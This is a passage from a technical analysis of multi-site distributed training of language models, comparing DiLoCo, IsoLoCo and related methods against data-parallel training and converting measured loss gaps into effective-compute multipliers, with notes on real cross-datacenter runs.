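Asynchronous training can remove the waiting that uneven speeds, congestion and short outages cause. Training also seems to tolerate some delay in the exchanges. *Not Every Sync Is Safe* (Twelftree, Lemphers and colleagues, 2026) varied the gap between exchanges from 128 to 512 steps to avoid busy periods on shared chips. The timing made little difference to the training loss, but the paper tested this only in short runs of a 135-million-parameter model on one machine. Reddy's simulation of fibre links showed that long or frequent outages do more harm.

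But asynchrony alone does not make updates smaller. Suppose two sites train a 5-billion-parameter model with one-second steps over a link capped at 0.4 gigabits per second. A 16-bit update is 80 gigabits and takes 200 seconds to send. Synchronous DiLoCo, exchanging updates every 100 steps, would keep the chips busy only a third of the time. Asynchronous sites could compute all the time, but they could exchange updates only once every 200 steps, and each update would arrive 200 steps late. That is far longer than the delays of up to 10 steps that did little harm in the Streaming DiLoCo tests.

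The cap would then reduce model quality instead of chip utilization. To avoid that, the developer still has to send less data. With 4-bit updates, each exchange would take 50 seconds, and sending the model in fragments would further shorten the delay for each part.

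## How model quality falls as the number of sites rises

DiLoCo usually reduces model quality more with eight sites than with two, even when the links are fast enough for every exchange. In slides on MuLoCo, Thérien and colleagues call this "DiLoCo's biggest problem". The relevant number is M, the number of copies of the model that train separately, so a group of sites with fast links between them can share one copy and count as a single site.

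### Why splitting a run harms the model

Between exchanges, the copies drift apart because each trains on different text. Koneputugodage and colleagues derive a limit on this drift for a simplified case, in which both the inner and the outer optimizer are plain gradient descent:

average squared distance between copies ≤ 2 × η² × σ² × H

Here η is the inner learning rate and σ² is the variance (noise) of one copy's gradient. The limit rises with the interval H. M doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects σ² because developers usually keep the total batch fixed and split it equally among the M copies. With eight copies, each gradient comes from an eighth of the text and has eight times the variance.

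Drift can harm the averaged model because real losses are not exactly quadratic in the weights. Two copies may both be on the floor of a curved valley in the loss while the point halfway between them is up on the side. If the loss were quadratic and the sites used plain gradient descent, the average of the copies' gradients would equal the gradient at their average weights, and the averaged model would follow the same path as data-parallel training. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) shows that gradient noise causes the drift and that the local curvature of the loss shapes it. The disagreement between copies can be used to estimate the directions in which the loss curves most sharply, where a small error in the weights raises the loss most.

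Smaller batches do further harm with AdamW because it divides each gradient by its typical size, which grows with noise. Suppose the true gradient for one weight is 0.1 and the noise from the whole batch is also about 0.1. The typical size is then 0.14, so the useful part of each step is 0.1 ÷ 0.14, or 71% of the learning rate. With an eighth of the batch, the noise rises to 0.28 and the typical size to 0.30, so the useful part falls to 33%. Averaging the eight model copies removes most of the noise but does not restore the lost progress.

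A developer can compensate with a higher learning rate or a larger total batch, though a higher learning rate also increases drift. The fits by Charles and colleagues imply that going from one copy to eight raises the best inner learning rate by about 80% and roughly doubles the best total batch.

The averaged update also gets shorter as M rises. He and colleagues measure how much of the copies' squared movement remains after averaging. If the copies' changes are equally long and at right angles to each other, that share is 1/M. The averaged update is then 1/√M as long as each change, or 35% with eight copies and 25% with 16. It would still shrink as M rises even if H were short, as long as the changes stayed nearly at right angles.

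These effects are hard to tell apart in practice. In the 1.5-billion-parameter tests by Koneputugodage and colleagues, with eight copies of the model, DiLoCo's perplexity after 10 billion tokens was 6.4% higher than with data-parallel training. With 16 copies, it was 16.1% higher, yet the greatest distance between any copy's weights and the average rose by only 5%. The difference between the copies' predictions was a better guide to training performance than the distance between their weights.

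Doubling the total batch, so that each of the 16 copies kept its old share, left the gap at 15.1%. Smaller shares may therefore not be the main cause of the gap, although the larger batch also halved the number of exchanges. The researchers kept the outer learning rate at 0.7, but the best rate rises with the number of copies, so part of the 16-copy gap is probably due to poor tuning. Some of it may also be due to chance, since the two data-parallel baselines used the same total batch and should have matched, but their perplexities differed by 1.8%.

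### Measured losses for up to eight copies

The most careful measurements come from Charles and colleagues, who searched for the best inner learning rate, outer learning rate and batch size for each combination of model size and number of copies. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, on 20 tokens per parameter, with 1, 2, 4 and 8 copies, synchronizing every 30 steps. They then used the results to predict settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, which would have taken too much compute to tune.

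The table gives DiLoCo's loss relative to data-parallel training.

| Parameters | Data-parallel loss | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 90 million | 3.167 | +0.5% | +1.5% | +3.1% |
| 180 million | 2.950 | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% |
| 335 million | 2.784 | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.460 | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% |
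| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.2% | +0.27% | Not tested |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.2% | +0.29% | Not tested |

The loss gap grows with the number of copies at every model size. It shrinks as models get larger, up to 2.4 billion parameters, but with four copies the absolute gap is the same, 0.006, at 2.4, 4 and 10 billion. The paper lists a relative gap of 0.18% for the 4-billion-parameter model, which would suggest a dip, but its raw losses of 2.230 and 2.224 give 0.27%.

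Three points are not enough to show that the gap has levelled off, because the two largest models ran on predicted settings. A second prediction method raised the loss of the 10-billion-parameter model with one copy from 2.086 to 2.103, an increase nearly three times the four-copy gap.

Larger models don't always lose less quality. Koneputugodage and colleagues found that an interval of 1,000 steps did little harm at 160 million parameters but noticeable harm at 600 million and 1.5 billion. They didn't retune the settings for each interval, and the smallest model trained on different text, so their result is weaker evidence than the table. It still suggests that large models tolerate drift only when the developer tunes the run well.

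### Why one copy beats data-parallel training

With a single copy of the model, DiLoCo's loss was 0.1% to 0.4% lower than that of data-parallel training at all nine sizes. A single copy needs no averaging, and the outer step makes the method a variant of Lookahead, an older optimizer.

Outer momentum probably helps because it averages over more steps. AdamW's running average of gradients, with the usual coefficient of 0.9, mostly reflects the last 10 steps. An outer momentum of 0.9 reflects about the last 10 rounds, or 300 steps, so it follows slower trends.

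Comparing against DiLoCo with one copy isolates the effect of splitting a run. The gap for eight copies then falls from 4.0% at 35 million parameters to 1.5% at 2.4 billion, compared with 3.9% to 1.1% against data-parallel training. The gap for four copies is 0.6% at 2.4 billion parameters and 0.5% at both 4 and 10 billion, about twice the gap against data-parallel training. Data-parallel training is still the right baseline for predicting how a multi-site run would compare with an existing model trained the ordinary way.

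### Eight copies of larger models

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports results for eight copies of models with up to 9 billion parameters each, but it compares benchmark scores instead of losses. The table gives average scores over seven text tests and seven vision tests, from training runs without simulated hardware failures.

| Model | Training tokens | Text: data-parallel | Text: Decoupled DiLoCo | Vision: data-parallel | Vision: Decoupled DiLoCo |
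|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |
| 2 billion | 1.3 trillion | 64.5 | 64.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| 5 billion | 1 trillion | 70.1 | 69.8 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| Mixture-of-experts, 2.8 billion active | 170 billion | 68.4 | 67.9 | 54.9 | 55.1 |

The text scores are about equal. Decoupled DiLoCo's small leads at 5 and 9 billion parameters come from BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, and without BoolQ it would be about 0.2 points behind at both sizes. In the three shorter runs of conventional models, it did worse on 18 of the 21 vision results, which looks like a real deficit. The deficit disappeared in the runs of a trillion tokens or more. Large developers train on many tokens per parameter, so the longer runs are more relevant to them.

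A loss gap of the size that Charles and colleagues found might not show up in scores like these. In other runs with a 2-billion-parameter model, the Google DeepMind team added compute and lowered the validation loss by about 0.8%, which raised the text average by only 0.5 to 0.7 points and the vision average by 1.9 to 2.6. A 1% loss gap would therefore change the text average by about a point, which is hard to distinguish from noise in a single run.

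The mixture-of-experts result is more surprising. Training normally includes a penalty that spreads tokens about evenly across the experts, but here each copy can balance only its own share of the tokens, not the whole batch. The copies might have come to use the experts differently, which would make their weights harder to average. The scores were still close, and the team reports comparable results for a model with 3.8 billion active parameters.

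Quality fell more when the number of copies rose from 8 to 16. For the 2-billion-parameter model trained on 26 billion tokens, the text average stayed about the same, but the vision average fell from 37.6 to 33.6. The team suggests that larger models and longer training could reduce this drop. Extra copies may also do less harm if they join for only part of a run. In one test, a 2-billion-parameter run that switched between 4 and 16 copies ended with a validation loss 0.23% higher than a run with 4 copies throughout. The same changes in batch size raised validation loss by 0.07% in data-parallel training.

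### Averaging lengths and directions separately

These results already include a remedy for the shortening that averaging causes. Decoupled DiLoCo uses radial-directional averaging, which treats the length and the direction of each outer gradient separately:

1. The syncer averages the lengths of the copies' outer gradients.
2. It scales each outer gradient to a length of 1 and averages the results to get a common direction.
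3. It makes an update that points in the common direction and has the average length.

Suppose two copies send the outer gradients (3, 0) and (0, 4). Plain averaging gives (1.5, 2.0), whose length is 2.5. Radial-directional averaging combines the average of the two lengths, 3.5, with the direction halfway between the two gradients, which gives about (2.5, 2.5). With this method, the update no longer gets shorter as copies are added, and the extra information is less than 0.05% of the total exchanged.

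The team applies this to all weights except the embedding (the table that turns tokens into numbers), where the copies' changes are often not close to right angles to each other. With eight copies of the 2-billion-parameter model, the new method raised the text average from 54.1 to 54.4 and the vision average from 34.2 to 37.6. The gains were larger with 16 copies, from 52.7 to 54.5 on text and from 28.2 to 33.6 on vision.

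A higher outer learning rate would also lengthen the update. When the copies' changes are at right angles to each other, radial-directional averaging has almost the same effect as multiplying that rate by the square root of M, the number of copies. Tuning the rate may therefore give some of the same improvement, but with radial-directional averaging the developer doesn't have to retune the outer optimizer whenever M changes.

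### Model merging and tests with up to 128 copies

Model merging has a similar problem. It combines several versions of one model, each trained further on a different task, into a single model. Plain averaging often works badly because the versions' changes interfere with each other, and the interference gets worse with more versions or longer training. Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, point out that DiLoCo without outer momentum is merging by plain averaging, repeated every round. They tested whether five merging methods could replace DiLoCo's averaging.

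Iso-C was the only alternative to plain averaging that clearly helped. With eight copies of a 178-million-parameter model and no outer momentum, it gave a loss of 2.929, compared with 2.990 for plain averaging. Two methods that drop part of each update did no better than averaging. Iso-C takes the averaged change to each weight matrix, breaks it into independent directions of different strengths, and sets every strength to their mean. Most of the benefit comes from weakening the few strongest directions, which would otherwise dominate the update.

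Horoi and colleagues added momentum to Iso-C and called the result IsoLoCo. They tested IsoLoCo and DiLoCo with up to 128 copies, while the earlier studies they cite used at most about 16 to 20. The table shows the loss relative to data-parallel training, with an interval of 30 steps.

| Copies | DiLoCo, 178 million | IsoLoCo, 178 million | DiLoCo, 512 million | IsoLoCo, 512 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
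| 2 | 0.0% | −1.0% | +0.2% | −1.5% |
| 4 | +1.0% | −0.6% | +0.8% | −1.3% |
| 8 | +2.4% | +0.3% | +1.6% | −0.9% |
| 16 | +4.3% | +1.7% | +2.8% | −0.2% |
| 32 | +6.8% | +3.9% | +5.1% | +1.6% |
| 64 | +10.9% | +6.3% | +8.7% | +3.2% |
| 128 | +16.5% | +9.7% | Not tested | Not tested |

The DiLoCo figures for eight copies closely match those of Charles and colleagues, who used different training text and found gaps of 2.3% at 180 million parameters and 1.7% at 550 million. Beyond eight copies, the gap grows by more than half with each doubling, so dozens of copies are much worse than a few, though there is no sudden point of failure.

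Adding copies of the model raised the loss more than lengthening the interval between synchronizations by the same factor. For a 178-million-parameter DiLoCo model trained with eight copies synchronized every 30 steps, making the interval eight times as long raised the loss by 0.058, while using eight times as many copies raised it by 0.245.

The results for high numbers of copies may be too pessimistic because the researchers kept the total batch size fixed. At 128 copies, each copy trained on only 4,096 tokens per step, or two passages of text. Charles and colleagues found that the best total batch size grows with the number of copies, so a larger batch might have reduced the loss. A larger batch would also have meant fewer training steps for the same amount of text.

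IsoLoCo's result also depends on the single-site baseline. With four copies of the smaller model, it is 0.6% better than data-parallel training but 0.8% worse than IsoLoCo with one copy. IsoLoCo's advantage over DiLoCo also shrinks when bandwidth is scarcest. With eight copies, it fell from 0.061 at an interval of 30 steps to 0.017 at 240 steps.

Google DeepMind's team, by contrast, found that plain averaging and radial-directional averaging both did better than Iso-C. The team suggests that merging methods suit models that have trained apart for a long time on different data, whereas Decoupled DiLoCo merges part of the model at almost every step. Tuning may also have contributed to the difference, since Horoi and colleagues had to try outer learning rates above 2 for the merging methods, well beyond the range that developers normally use for DiLoCo.

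Using Muon as the inner optimizer also helps when there are more copies. Thérien and colleagues explain that Muon's updates are more consistent from copy to copy than AdamW's. Muon and IsoLoCo both even out the strengths of different update directions, so their benefits overlap. At 128 copies, using Muon inside IsoLoCo lowered the loss by a further 0.9%, but the loss was still well above that of data-parallel training.

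### Where measurement ends

Tests with more copies tend to use smaller models. The main exceptions are two tests of 15-billion-parameter models with 16 copies, one using DiLoCo and the other MuLoCo. Thérien and colleagues extrapolated the settings for both from models of up to 3.1 billion parameters.

| Copies | Largest model | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 10 billion | Loss, predicted settings (Charles and colleagues) |
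| 8 | 2.4 billion | Loss, tuned settings (Charles and colleagues) |
| 8 | 9 billion | Benchmark scores (*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*) |
| 16 | 15 billion | Loss, extrapolated settings (Thérien and colleagues) |
| 32 and 64 | 512 million | Loss, partly tuned settings (Horoi and colleagues) |
| 128 | 178 million | Loss, tuned settings except batch size (Horoi and colleagues) |

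Even a short extrapolation depends heavily on the assumed pattern. For eight copies of a 10-billion-parameter model, the curves Charles and colleagues fitted to their smaller models imply that the gap in loss from data-parallel training is about zero. If the absolute gap instead kept shrinking at its average rate between 35 million and 2.4 billion parameters, it would be about 0.7% of the loss. If the gap levelled off after 2.4 billion, as it seems to for four copies, it would be a little over 1%. The fitted curves also imply that four copies would slightly beat data-parallel training at 10 billion parameters, but they did not.

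Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt run would need a much longer extrapolation, because its model would have 72 trillion parameters, about 140,000 times as many as a 512-million-parameter model used in the tests. With one copy at each of its 23 sites, the run falls between the tests with 16 and 32 copies, where DiLoCo's gap for that smaller model was 2.8% and 5.1%. A larger model would probably have a smaller gap. But going from 178 to 512 million parameters reduced the gap proportionally less with 32 or 64 copies than with 16, so results for a few copies may overstate how much size helps a run with many.

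## Turning the losses into an effective-compute multiplier

An analyst converts a rise in loss into lost compute by using a scaling law to find how much compute a single-site run would have needed to reach the same loss. The lost compute is the difference between that amount and what the real run used.

### Reading lost compute off the curve

Charles and colleagues fitted a power law to the losses of their data-parallel runs, where N is the number of parameters:

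loss ≈ 18.129 × N^(−0.0953)

They trained every model on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so along this curve it grows with the square of N. The conversion then takes three steps:

1. Divide the multi-site loss by the loss of a single-site run of the same size.
2. Raise the result to the power −1/0.0953. This gives the relative size of the single-site model that would have reached the multi-site loss.
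3. Square that to get the share of compute left.

In one line:

share of compute left = (multi-site loss ÷ single-site loss)^(−21)

For the model with 2.4 billion parameters, the loss was 2.351 with eight copies and 2.326 with data-parallel training, a ratio of 1.0107. Step 2 turns this ratio into a scaling factor of 0.894, so a single site could have matched the eight copies with a model of 2.15 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens instead of 48 billion. That would have taken 0.894² = 0.80 of the compute, so about 20% was lost. As a rule of thumb, each 1% increase in loss at this scale corresponds to about 19% less effective compute.

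The result is sensitive to small errors. If either loss were off by 0.005, the multiplier would move by nearly 0.04.

Step 1 uses two measured losses because the curve doesn't pass exactly through every run. At 10 billion parameters, data-parallel training reached a loss of 2.090, while the curve gives 2.020. On the curve, a loss of 2.090 corresponds to a model of 7 billion parameters, which would give this run a multiplier of 0.49 even though it had no slow link. Dividing one measured loss by another cancels most of this error.

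Researchers use the same kind of conversion to compare optimizers. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight* (2026) reports that AdamW needs 1.55 times as much compute as Muon to reach a loss of 2.635. Refitting the curve to random resamples of the runs gave a range of 1.49 to 1.63.

The multiplier also depends on the choice of single-site baseline. Against DiLoCo with one copy, which reached a loss of 2.317, the eight-copy multiplier falls from 0.80 to 0.74. The gap can be much larger when the baseline uses a different optimizer. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* tested 96 copies of a 512-million-parameter model with SPlus, an optimizer related to SOAP, and got a loss of 2.663. Interpolating between the paper's single-site runs gives a multiplier of 0.62 against SPlus, but only 0.42 against SOAP, the best single-site optimizer in the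 test. The lower figure applies to a developer who could use SOAP at a single site.

### Multiplying by utilisation

Suppose four sites train the 10-billion-parameter model with DiLoCo, exchanging updates every 30 steps over links of 20 gigabits per second. If a step takes 0.8 seconds, the chips compute for 24 seconds and then wait 8 seconds for 160 gigabits to arrive, so utilisation is 75%. The measured loss was 2.096 with four copies and 2.090 with data-parallel training, a difference that converts to a quality factor of 0.94.

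0.75 × 0.94 ≈ 0.71

The four sites are therefore equivalent to about 2.8 sites. Data-parallel training over the same links would have no quality loss, but the chips would be idle for 8 seconds after every 0.8 seconds of computing. The multiplier would then be 0.09, so the four sites together would achieve less than one site alone.

Both factors have to come from the same settings. Lengthening the interval to 300 steps would raise utilisation to 97%, but the quality factor of 0.94 would no longer apply, because Charles and colleagues measured it at 30 steps. The losses they report already include the penalty from larger batches, so subtracting it again would count it twice.

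### One law for all site counts, or one for each

To estimate the multiplier for larger models, an analyst has to assume how the loss gap changes with model size. Charles and colleagues fitted their data in two ways and got conflicting results.

The joint law covers every model size and number of copies with one formula:

loss ≈ 19.226 × N^(−0.0985) × M^0.0116

Converting the effect of M into compute gives

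share of compute left, relative to one copy = M^(−2 × 0.0116 ÷ 0.0985) ≈ M^(−0.24)

This multiplier is 0.85 for two copies, 0.72 for four and 0.61 for eight. N cancels out, so the multiplier is the same for a model with 35 million parameters as for one with a trillion. The measurements don't support that. Going from one copy to eight raised the loss by 4.0% in the smallest model and 1.5% at 2.4 billion parameters, while the joint law implies 2.4% at every size. The law is too pessimistic at 2.4 billion parameters, where the measured multiplier for eight copies is 0.74.

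The alternative is to fit a separate curve for each number of copies, which gives 19.762 × N^(−0.0992) for four copies and 21.051 × N^(−0.1018) for eight. Both curves are steeper than the one for data-parallel training, so they cross it, at about 4 billion parameters for four copies and just under 10 billion for eight. Beyond those sizes, splitting the run would supposedly improve the model. The table converts the measured losses and the fitted curves into multipliers relative to data-parallel training.

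| Parameters | 4 copies, measured | 4 copies, fitted | 8 copies, measured | 8 copies, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 180 million | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| 550 million | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 2.4 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 4 billion | 0.95 | 1.00 | Not tested | 0.89 |
| 10 billion | 0.94 | 1.08 | Not tested | 1.00 |

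The separate curves match the data well up to 2.4 billion parameters, the largest size used to fit them. The two larger runs with four copies test the curves beyond that range, and they did not show the predicted improvement, as the loss of compute stayed at 5% to 6%. Those runs used predicted settings, but so did the data-parallel runs they were compared with.

The separate fits give implausible results when extrapolated further. For eight copies of a trillion-parameter model, they give a multiplier of 1.9, which would mean that cutting the links between sites nearly doubled the chips' effective compute.

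Two other results suggest caution about curves that cross. In the Streaming DiLoCo experiments, Douillard and colleagues fitted a slope of −0.135 for their method and −0.131 for data-parallel training, so that gap should close too, but it had not visibly closed at 4 billion parameters. Thérien and colleagues found that the gap for DiLoCo with eight copies shrank from 2.8% at 150 million parameters to 1.5% at 1.8 billion, then rose to 1.7% at 3.1 billion.

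Optimizer research also shows that a small difference in fitted slopes is an unreliable guide to results at larger scale. Curves in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) imply that Muon should fall behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters. But when Thérien and colleagues trained models with 15 billion parameters, Muon was still ahead, with a loss of 1.875 against 1.901. The two papers used different data and tuning, so this isn't a direct test of the curves.

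For a handful of sites, assuming that the compute loss levels off is safer than assuming that it disappears. The loss would then be about 6% for four copies and below 20% for eight, if the developer tunes the run well and the copies exchange updates every 30 steps.

### From eight sites to thousands

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the results of Charles and colleagues to estimate the penalty for training across many small sites. Going from one node to eight is equivalent to dividing training compute by 1.5, a multiplier of 0.67. This falls between the 0.74 measured at 2.4 billion parameters and the 0.61 from the joint law. The article estimates that 10,000 nodes would "naively" need 6 times as much compute as centralised training.

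Both of Epoch AI's figures fit a compute penalty of M^0.195. The joint law has a slightly larger exponent, which makes the penalty almost 9 times at 10,000 nodes. The bigger problem is that both formulas extrapolate three orders of magnitude beyond their data, which cover at most eight copies.

With dozens of copies, the penalty can rise much faster than Epoch AI's formula predicts. In *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, a 512-million-parameter model trained with AdamW and 96 copies ended with a loss of 2.958. A single-site model with 178 million parameters reached a lower loss, 2.880, with about an eighth of the compute. The penalty at 96 copies was therefore more than a factor of 8, compared with 2.4 from the formula.

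With SPlus, the same test gives a penalty of about 2.4 relative to the best single-site optimizer, which is consistent with the formula. So the penalty depends heavily on the optimizer as well as the number of sites. Larger models would probably lose less, but nobody has measured how much less with this many copies.

### When the quality factor splits into parts

It is convenient to treat the quality factor as a product:

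quality factor ≈ factor for number of sites × factor for interval × factor for compression

This works when each change raises the loss by the same percentage whatever the other settings are. Compression to 4 bits is an easy case because its factor is close to 1. In tests by Thérien and colleagues, DiLoCo's loss was 2.724 without compression and 2.723 to 2.727 with various 4-bit schemes. Based on the slope of their scaling curve, the worst of these is equivalent to losing less than 2% of the compute. Their best 2-bit scheme for DiLoCo reached 2.748, which is equivalent to losing roughly 12%.

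Combining heavier compression with long synchronization intervals raises the loss more than their separate effects imply. In the SparseLoCo tests by Sarfi and colleagues, the loss expected from the separate effects was 2.75, but the measured loss was 2.96. On the curve from Charles and colleagues, those losses correspond to effective-compute multipliers of about 0.63 and 0.13.

The number of sites and the interval also interact. *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* describes a test in which copies of a 178-million-parameter model averaged their weights after every step, so they could not drift apart. With AdamW, the loss still rose, because each copy rescaled its own noisy gradient before the averaging. The table compares these results with those at the usual interval of 30 steps. Data-parallel training reached a loss of 2.880.

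| Copies | Loss, H = 1 | Loss, H = 30 | Increase from longer interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.932 | 2.952 | 0.7% |
| 64 | 3.157 | 3.208 | 1.6% |

Most of the increase in loss comes from the number of copies, but the increase from the longer interval more than doubles between 8 and 64 copies. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the interval, because only the runs with 30 steps used outer momentum. With Muon and eight copies, the longer interval gave a lower loss (2.887) than the shorter one (2.979).

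*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models efficiency as a product of such factors and finds that the number of sites usually accounts for most of the loss. Multiplying the factors gives a reasonable first estimate when the settings are mild. For a long interval, strong compression or many sites, the analyst needs a test of the whole combination.

### How the form of the scaling law changes the answer

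The power law used so far implies that loss would fall to zero with enough compute. Real text is never fully predictable, so many researchers add a floor, the irreducible loss. Only the part of the loss above the floor then responds to compute:

share of compute left = ((multi-site loss − floor) ÷ (single-site loss − floor))^(−1 ÷ b)

Here b describes how fast the part above the floor shrinks as compute grows. For data-parallel training with AdamW, Thérien and colleagues found a b of 0.195 and a floor of 1.711. Their DiLoCo model with 3.1 billion parameters and eight copies had a loss of 2.181, against 2.145 for data-parallel training. The same two losses give three different multipliers:

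| How the curve is drawn | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Power law without a floor, through the 150-million and 3.1-billion models | 0.77 |
| Slope between the 1.8-billion and 3.1-billion models | 0.71 |
| Fitted law with a floor of 1.711 | 0.66 |

Thérien and colleagues tested the laws by fitting them to models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and predicting the loss of larger ones. At 3.1 billion parameters, the average error was about 6% without a floor and 1% with one. At 15 billion, it was about 16% without a floor and 6% with one. But the law with a floor still predicted too high a loss at 15 billion after it was refitted to include the 3.1-billion models. They conclude that a floor of 1.711 is probably too high, so the best multiplier likely lies between the extremes.

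The floor is hard to estimate from small runs. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports fitted floors of 0.85, 1.23 and 1.62 for three ways of training dense models. When the loss gap is small, an analyst can avoid estimating the floor by using single-site runs with losses just below and above the multi-site loss, since only the slope between them matters. This method doesn't work for a multi-site run larger than any single-site run.

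The compute lost in such a run depends on whether the gap stays constant or shrinks along with the rest of the loss. On the curve with a floor of 1.711, the constant four-copy gap of 0.006 that Charles and colleagues found amounts to losing about 7% of the compute at 3.1 billion parameters. With 100 times as much compute, the same gap would amount to losing about 16%, because the curve is flatter there.

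Charles and colleagues used four formulas to predict the losses at 2.4 billion parameters from smaller models, and compared their errors. A formula with a constant absolute gap had an average error of 0.43%, about the same as the joint law. The best formula, in which the number of copies changes the slope of the curve, had an error of 0.25%. Even that error is equivalent to about 5% of the compute, as much as the four-copy penalty.

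### Over-training makes the same gap more expensive

Developers often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Charles and colleagues tried 4 and 16 times that ratio with up to four copies of the model. The loss curves for DiLoCo and data-parallel training stayed nearly parallel, even though the researchers did not retune the settings.

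A gap that stays the same still costs more compute when the model is over-trained. Late in a long run, the size of the model limits its quality and extra tokens lower the loss only slightly, so a developer needs many of them to close a small gap. A law with separate terms for parameters (N) and tokens (D) shows the effect. The version for AdamW in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* is

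loss ≈ 21.43 × N^(−0.1555) + 276.4 × D^(−0.2804) + 1.73

The next table applies it to a 2.4-billion-parameter model whose loss is 0.025 too high, the gap Charles and colleagues measured with eight copies. The equivalent single-site run can have either the same model size and fewer tokens, or a model size and token count reduced in proportion.

| Tokens per parameter | Multiplier, same model size | Multiplier, smaller model and fewer tokens |
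|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 80 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 320 | 0.53 | 0.72 |

If the developer needs a model of exactly this size, a gap that wastes about a quarter of the compute at 20 tokens per parameter wastes almost half at 320, assuming the gap stays the same. But the gap may shrink with longer training, since Decoupled DiLoCo's deficit on vision tests disappeared in runs of a trillion tokens or more.

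### Why equal benchmark scores can hide the loss

Thérien and colleagues' 3.1-billion-parameter models scored almost the same on seven benchmarks, averaging 55.56% with data-parallel AdamW and 55.44% with DiLoCo using four copies. But DiLoCo's loss was 1.0% higher, which is equivalent to losing about 18% of the compute at the slope between their two largest tuned models.

Benchmark averages rise too slowly with compute to reveal a difference of this size. Going from 3.1 to 15 billion parameters took about 25 times as much compute and raised the average benchmark score of the data-parallel models by 10.6 points. If the score rises by the same amount with each doubling of compute, losing a fifth of the compute should lower it by only 0.7 points.

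Chance differences between models can be just as large. DiLoCo with two copies averaged 54.76%, 0.7 points below the version with four copies, even though its loss was lower (2.155 against 2.166). Some tests also barely distinguish between models of this size. On MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, the data-parallel model scored 30% and the DiLoCo models with two or more copies scored between 27% and 30%. A multi-site model could therefore "match" a single-site one on benchmarks with a multiplier of only 0.8, so the analyst needs the validation losses to detect the gap.

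## What multi-site training runs have shown

Developers of real multi-site runs have rarely published the validation loss of a matching single-site run, so their reports are more useful for checking estimates of training speed than estimates of model quality. Large companies have connected their own datacenters with fast fibre but disclosed very little about the results. Smaller companies and academic groups have trained over ordinary internet connections and disclosed much more, but they used far less compute.

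### Fast links

Google trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, in several datacenters at once. According to *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on these models, Google grouped its chips into "SuperPods" of 4,096, split the model within each SuperPod and used data-parallel training across SuperPods. Google considered its network fast enough for synchronising them at every training step. It did not disclose the model's size, the number of sites, the distances between them or the bandwidth.

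The sites used to train Gemini Ultra may have been close together. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes three Google campuses around Omaha about 24 kilometres apart, and a fourth about 80 kilometres away in Lincoln. It doesn't say that Google trained Gemini Ultra there, but "multiple datacenters" could easily mean neighbouring campuses like these. The phrase can also mean adjacent buildings. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a Meta cluster that spans several nearby buildings on a single fast network. A cap on links between sites would not affect such a cluster.

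OpenAI has confirmed that it used multiple clusters to train GPT-4.5, but has given no figures for the distance between them, their links or the efficiency of the run.

NVIDIA published the most useful measurement on a fast link. It trained a 340-billion-parameter model, Nemotron-4, on 3,072 of its AI chips (GPUs) in one datacenter, then repeated the test with half the GPUs in Chicago and half in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometres away. The two sites together reached over 96% of the single-site speed, with the GPUs running at 49% of their peak rate, down from 51%. The software added up gradients within each site, then exchanged the totals in chunks while the GPUs kept computing. Because the sites still synchronised at every step, model quality should not have suffered, though NVIDIA published no quality comparison.

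NVIDIA also didn't report the link's bandwidth. If the GPUs were H100s, with a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, and the batch was 10 million tokens, a step would take about 14 seconds and each exchange would be 5.4 terabits. With good overlap, a link of 600 gigabits per second could finish the exchange during the backward pass. With no overlap, keeping the wait to 4% of the step would require 10 terabits per second. The result is consistent with either case, so it shows that distance need not be a problem but doesn't show how much bandwidth the run needed.

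The round trip between the two sites took 21 milliseconds, under 0.2% of a 14-second step. A round trip between the US coasts takes 43 milliseconds, and even ten of them would add only about 3% to a step of that length. Patel and colleagues had argued that this delay would be hard to overcome in ordinary synchronous training, which looks too pessimistic for data-parallel training with long steps.

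Microsoft is connecting its Fairwater sites, which it designed for AI training, through a dedicated wide-area network. Scott Guthrie, a Microsoft executive, said in 2025 that the network supports up to 400 terabits per second, presumably in total rather than per link. Microsoft does not appear to have published speed or quality figures for a training run across these sites.

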